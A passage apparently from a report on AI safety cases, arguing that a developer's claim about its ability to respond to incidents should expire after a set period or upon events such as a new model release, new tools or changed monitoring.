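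Finally, the claim should have an expiry date. Burton and McDermid recommend that an assurance case state how often people will review it or which events will trigger a review. For the invented developer, the claim could expire after six months, or earlier if the developer releases a new model, gives the model a new tool or changes its monitoring. The developer could then keep the model available only if the rest of the safety case justified doing so without relying on the developer's ability to respond. Otherwise, it would have to restrict access until it had completed new exercises. A company that releases a model every three months would be running exercises almost constantly, but it could run fewer by releasing models less often.
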